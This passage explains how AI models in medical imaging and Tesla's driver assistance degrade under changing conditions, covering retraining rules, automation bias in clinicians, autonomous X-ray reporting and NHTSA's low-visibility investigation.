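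Labelling is the main expense, and Ong and colleagues don't yet know the minimum number of scans needed for each stage of the disease. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. A test on diseased eyes alone wouldn't reveal that the model had got worse on healthy ones.

More data doesn't guarantee a better model. In *AEGIS* (October 2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI, adding data from new patients each time. They tested each version on a fixed set of scans and on the latest batch.

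| Training scans | Overlap score, fixed set | Overlap score, latest batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 0.726 | 0.836 |
| 1,350 | 0.742 | 0.892 |
| 1,750 | 0.714 | 0.900 |
| 2,150 | 0.707 | 0.931 |

After 1,350 scans, the model improved on new batches but got slightly worse on the fixed test set. Some scans were taken before surgery and others after treatment, and brains look different in the two groups, so the model may have adapted to one group and become less accurate on the other. But each batch contained different patients, and some batches may have been easier. If the hospital's patients have changed permanently, a fixed test set can also make a useful update look harmful.

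### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, and the manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to do so. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's current final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

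For example, a plan could allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set falls by no more than 2 points. The plan would not cover adding a new disease. Roschewitz and colleagues note that automatic alignment would also need regulators' agreement and human oversight, because it changes a device's outputs after approval.

The guidance isn't binding, and the rules are still developing. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper sets no requirements, but according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers of these devices may have to monitor the underlying foundation model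 as well as their own product, which matters for medical VLMs built on another company's model.

In the European Union, medical AI must comply with both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the AI Act lets manufacturers make changes without a new assessment if they documented them in advance, but that the EU has no full equivalent of the FDA's plans. They also cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the FDA's database, which found that the reporting system can't capture gradual drift because drift doesn't count as an adverse event.

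### AEGIS

Regulators ask for rules on updates but leave the details to manufacturers. AEGIS is a proposed set of such rules, which Afdideh and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*. After each round of retraining, it makes one of four decisions about the new version:

- Reject it if it falls below a safety floor.
- Send it for clinical review if it is noticeably worse than a fixed reference.
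- Approve it conditionally if the incoming data have drifted moderately.
- Approve it if it passes every check.

A separate alarm warns that the version already in use may be unsafe. The researchers demonstrated the system on a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records, with a reference sensitivity of 0.723, a permitted drop of 0.015, and a safety floor of 0.65.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity of new version | Decision | Alarm |
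|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same hospital | 0.753 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Another hospital | 0.809 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, after the other hospital's data had entered training | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and labels | 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

Round 8 shows a weakness in the rules. The system approved the new model even though it was less sensitive than the one sent for review in round 7 and fell below the reference by more than the permitted drop. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler version of their rules, without the alarm, would have sent the new model for review. A manufacturer adopting AEGIS should probably keep the simpler version's check.

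The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to trigger particular decisions, so these rounds test the rules but not their value to patients. With real data from two hospitals, the drift score separated the hospitals perfectly in batches of 100 patients but never reached the alert threshold. It reached the threshold in 11% of batches of 200 and in all batches of 500. A small clinic would therefore need to lower the threshold or wait a long time to collect enough patients.

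The brain-tumour test used simpler rules that allowed only approval or rejection. Of 12 new versions, the system approved five and rejected seven. It rejected the last five because each scored below the best released version on the fixed set, although all were above the safety floor of 0.676. The paper describes its thresholds as illustrative. AEGIS assumes that experts have correctly labelled every new batch, and the researchers didn't measure how much staff time or computing it would need.

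In one of those rounds, the system rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one. In that situation, restoring an earlier version may not help, because that version could fail on the same new images. Until a correction passes a labelled test, the hospital can use the model only for scanners and patients for which there is recent evidence of its accuracy, or have people read the images without the model.

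## How perception errors reach clinical and driving decisions

A model's wrong score harms someone only if it changes what a person or machine does. A threshold, an alert and usually a human response come between the score and any harm, and each can stop the error or enlarge it.

### From score to action

| Step | Breast screening | Driver assistance | How an error can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A cancer scores 0.4 instead of 0.8 | Glare lowers the score for a stopped car | Nothing marks the image as unfamiliar |
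| Threshold | 0.4 is below the cut-off of 0.5 | The score is too low to count as an object | A small shift moves many cases across the cut-off |
| Alert | No mark appears on the mammogram | No warning sounds | A missed case looks the same as a clear one |
| Human response | The radiologist looks less closely | The driver looks away | People rely on a system that has usually been right |
| Action | The woman goes home until her next screening | The car doesn't brake | The harm may come before anyone checks |

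A radiologist can look at a flagged image and dismiss a false alarm, but a radiologist who reviews only flagged images will never see the findings the software missed. Patients can also be affected when software declines to give an answer. In Thai clinics, patients had to travel to a specialist because the software had rejected their photographs.

### A screening programme for 10,000 people

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease, with a model that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The model flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so the programme recalls 585 people for further tests, and about 15% of them have the disease. Then a scanner update lowers specificity to 90%. The model still flags 90 sick people, but it now flags 990 healthy ones. Recalls rise to 1,080, and only 8% of the people recalled have the disease.

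With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $\pi$, the share of recalled people who have the disease is

$$\frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

Healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so the second term in the denominator dominates. Losing five points of specificity doubles it.

A small change in scores can cause this. If healthy people's scores follow a bell curve, raising them by 0.36 standard deviations lowers specificity from 95% to 90%. The table also includes two cases in which everyone's scores move by that amount, assuming that sick people's scores follow a bell curve of the same width.

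| Change in scores | People recalled | Share with disease | Sick people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| Healthy people's scores rise | 1,080 | 8% | 10 |
| Everyone's scores rise | 1,085 | 9% | 5 |
| Everyone's scores fall | 303 | 27% | 18 |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to notice. Missed cases nearly double, but recalls fall by almost half and a larger share of them turn out to be ill. A clinic that tracks only the number of recalls and the share of recalled people who are ill would think its programme had improved.

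A radiologist who reviews the flagged images can keep many false alarms from leading to further tests. Suppose the radiologist dismisses 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 5% of the real cases. The number of people sent for further tests then rises from about 185 to 284. Without the review, it would rise from 585 to 1,080. But the radiologist has 495 more images to review and finds one real case in every 12 flagged images instead of one in 6.5, which may tempt them to dismiss flags quickly. The software update in Aberdeen had a bigger effect than the change in this example, roughly tripling the mammography program's recall rate.

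### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Human review works best when the person's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone misses 20. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 2. If the radiologist accepts half of the model's wrong "normal" answers without a proper look, they both miss 6. If a scanner change then doubles the model's misses to 20, they both miss 4 with independent errors and 12 without a proper look at half of the wrong answers. The overlap is larger for hard cases such as faint tumours, which both are more likely to miss.

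When experiments deliberately give clinicians wrong advice, the clinicians often accept it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

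| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group gave the correct grade less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures don't translate directly into missed cancers, because a grade that is one step off may not change what happens to the patient. A system that is wrong 30% of the time also makes more errors than most products do on familiar images, though not necessarily more than a product does after a bad scanner change.

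Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a closer equivalent of distribution shift in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The AI predictions the clinicians saw came from either an ordinary model or one with a built-in bias. One biased model reported COPD when the X-ray was blurred, a shortcut much like the image-quality ones described earlier.

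| Advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. A clinician could have noticed when a map highlighted the wrong area, but the maps recovered only about two points, a difference that chance could explain.

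These results imply that the gains from ordinary advice and the losses from biased advice cancel when about 20% of cases come with biased advice, the share $x$ at which $2.9(1-x) = 11.3x$. A tool that helps a hospital's clinicians on average could therefore stop helping if a new scanner biased its advice on about one patient in five. The figure applies only to this mix of clinicians and cases.

Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with the relevant area marked on the image and 85.3% with a general description of how the AI worked. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with the marked area and 26.1% with the description.

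Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed an AI course that covered checking a model's output. They worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since half of their cases had sound advice, the loss on the other half was probably larger. The cases were text, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors treat advice than of how they read images.

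All four experiments used artificial cases, and no participant was responsible for a real patient. Clinicians treating real patients may be more careful than the participants were, or less careful because a product that is right 98 times in 100 gives them little practice at catching errors.

### When people and AI do better together

AI support has improved results in real breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and that the AI group required 44% fewer readings.

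Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*Lancet*, 2026) therefore counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, so the AI group did at least as well. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

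A German study shows how the timing of a software alert can matter. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. For very suspicious ones, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged them normal. This happened 3,959 times. Radiologists accepted the alert 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had labelled normal.

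The "normal" label appears before the radiologist's own reading and may discourage a close look, whereas the safety net comes afterwards and can't influence that reading. The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, but radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

The screening results are consistent with the experiments because the trials measured the average effect of advice that was mostly right, while the experiments isolated the effect of wrong advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.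 This is mildly encouraging for cases where a model has deteriorated, since people would then be better than the model, but only if they realise it.

People can also lose skill while the model works well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that marks polyps. In procedures done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, switching off a faulty model won't immediately restore the clinic's earlier accuracy.

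### "Normal" chest X-rays without a radiologist

Autonomous reporting removes the human check for some patients. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, published in April 2026, makes the case for a UK system in which software would report the chest X-rays it considers normal and send the rest to a radiologist. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. An estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. The present system also misses some findings and catches others late, since a delayed report can delay a cancer diagnosis. The article argues that software should have to match the standard set for human reporters.

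To avoid missing disease, developers set the threshold so that only X-rays that look clearly normal count as normal. Studies have reported sensitivity above 99% at such thresholds, with specificity between 28% and 67%. The software would therefore report that share of the normal X-rays, and radiologists would still read the others. A radiologist who sees a normal X-ray labelled "abnormal" might order an unnecessary scan.

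"Normal" has no agreed definition, which affects both the saving and the risk. An elderly patient with chronic lung disease may have an X-ray that is normal for that patient but would be worrying in a 20-year-old. What a normal X-ray means also depends on why the doctor ordered it. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, but software that uses only the image has no access to these details.

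UK law currently prohibits AI from reporting X-rays autonomously. The regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report, and they define a report as a clinical evaluation, which involves more than interpreting the image. Data protection law would also let patients opt out of a purely automated decision. Oxipit, which makes chest X-ray software, already has a European CE mark for autonomous reporting of X-rays with no abnormality. Nobody has settled whether the manufacturer or the hospital would be responsible for a missed cancer. In a survey the article cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

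Autonomous reporting also removes one of the usual ways of finding errors, the discrepancy audit, in which hospitals compare one reader's report with another's. If no radiologist has read the X-ray, there is no radiologist's report to compare. The article proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software classified as normal, because staff report too few adverse events for hospitals to rely on those reports.

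A small drop in sensitivity can nearly triple the share of normal reports that are wrong. If a hospital group takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, half of them abnormal, and uses software with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity, the software will report 25,500 X-rays as normal, and 500 of those reports (2.0%) will be wrong. If a change of scanner lowers sensitivity to 97% and leaves specificity unchanged, 1,500 of 26,500 normal reports (5.7%) will be wrong.

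| Monthly audit of 100 "normal" X-rays | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors found | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Chance of finding five or more | about 5% | about 67% |

If the group investigates whenever an audit finds five or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once every 20 months and about a two-in-three chance each month of noticing the change. Until it does, the software will report about 83 extra abnormal X-rays a month as normal. A hospital a tenth of the size would also need to check 100 X-rays a month for the same certainty, nearly half of those its software reports. Many of the errors would be minor, since "abnormal" includes old scars. An audit would therefore have to count serious errors separately, and those are rarer and harder to track.

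The audit could also keep radiologists in practice at recognizing normal X-rays. Radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like, according to the article, and trainees need normal X-rays to learn from. One suggestion in the article is to randomly put some of the X-rays the software called normal back on radiologists' lists. If radiologists weren't told which ones these were, their readings would also give the hospital an audit that the software's answer could not influence.

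### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It relies only on cameras, so the driver has to take over when the cameras' view is too poor. Tesla introduced a degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. This system is supposed to detect a poor view and alert the driver. It does the same job as the quality filters that reject eye photographs, but it has to work while the car is moving. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether it warns drivers in time.

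On 18 March 2026, NHTSA opened the current stage of its investigation into Tesla's FSD, an engineering analysis titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

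The investigation covers glare, fog and airborne dust, not darkness in general. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle can't clear, and notes that headlights can deal with some darkness and wipers with some rain.

The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles, and its scope has since changed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described the possible defect as a failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. The narrower current wording describes a failure to detect the system's own degraded state and warn the driver.

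### What NHTSA has asked about the warning

The form of the alert matters as well as its timing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) refers to a 2024 update that changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking at the road or a phone may miss a silent yellow message. In the request, sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and whether the company had tested its effect on drivers. NHTSA also wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening.

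The same letter asks for the detector's true and false positives, its threshold, and any changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. These questions concern the same trade-off as in screening. An alert that went off whenever the sun was low would annoy drivers, and they would learn to ignore it, while a stricter threshold would delay some real warnings.

Drivers may also have overestimated the system. The letter quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replying to someone who said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In separate correspondence, NHTSA objected to a feature that it feared would encourage drowsy drivers to turn on FSD.

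As a safeguard, Tesla's cars mainly use a cabin camera to monitor the driver, but this check can fail in some of the same conditions that impair the outside cameras. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, the camera monitoring doesn't work in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers often put on sunglasses when the sun is low, which is also when glare affects the outside cameras.

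### Tesla's position and the state of the investigation

Tesla says the driver is responsible. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* section of its owner's manual states that the system needs a fully attentive driver who is ready to act at all times, and that low light, direct sun, fog, rain and snow can significantly degrade its performance. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which covers a separate investigation of FSD, reports that Tesla has made the same argument to regulators and in court.

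Tesla also began work on a software update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, according to NHTSA's summary of the first stage, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance from glare. Working from raw sensor counts could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover detail from a saturated pixel or from light that fog has scattered.

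Musk has defended using only cameras, arguing that people drive with their eyes and that radar added more noise than information. Tesla says FSD is far safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation.

Little of Tesla's technical evidence is public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that releasing its answers about reduced visibility would help competitors. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents then on NHTSA's case page were redacted or were requests for redaction.

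The nine crashes don't show how dangerous FSD is in fog. The 3.2 million figure counts vehicles equipped with the system, not those that used it in poor visibility, and nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in such conditions or how often human drivers crash in them. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not a breakdown by weather. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA is looking at six more incidents.

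An open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. An engineering analysis can give NHTSA a basis for seeking a recall, as Transport Topics reported, but it can also end without one. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports of a recall over the visibility warning or that NHTSA had closed the case.

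### How much time there is to intervene

| Setting | Time before the error takes effect | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A misread dimension on a drawing | Usually days, until someone makes the part | A person who compares the reading with the drawing |
| A false alarm in screening | Days to weeks, until further tests | The radiologist who reviews the image |
| A missed cancer in screening | Months or years | A second reader, if one sees the image |
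| A wrong "normal" report on a chest X-ray | From minutes to months, depending on the illness | The doctor who ordered it, who could request a radiologist's review |
| A vehicle hidden by glare or fog | Seconds | The driver |

More time to correct an error helps only if someone has a reason to look again. There may be a year to correct a missed cancer, but the woman has a letter saying her mammogram was clear, so she may see no reason to ask for another look. With the chest X-ray, a second look depends largely on whether the patient's doctor thinks the report fits the symptoms.

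For the driver, the limit is physical. Suppose a car travelling at speed $v$ approaches a stationary vehicle, the driver takes $t_r$ seconds to understand the alert and press the brake, and the car then slows at a rate $a$. To stop in time, the driver needs the alert at least

$$t = t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is 4.6 seconds, or 139 metres. With an alert two seconds ahead, the car hits the obstacle before the driver has touched the brake. A driver who has stopped paying attention could easily need longer than 2.5 seconds.

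The time the software takes to recognise fog also reduces the time left to stop. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla for three separate intervals: from the obstruction coming into view to its recognition, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to the system disengaging. It has also asked whether the car slows down before handing over control. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a car with the same brakes and driver can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 86 km/h or less, even if the alert comes the instant the obstacle appears.
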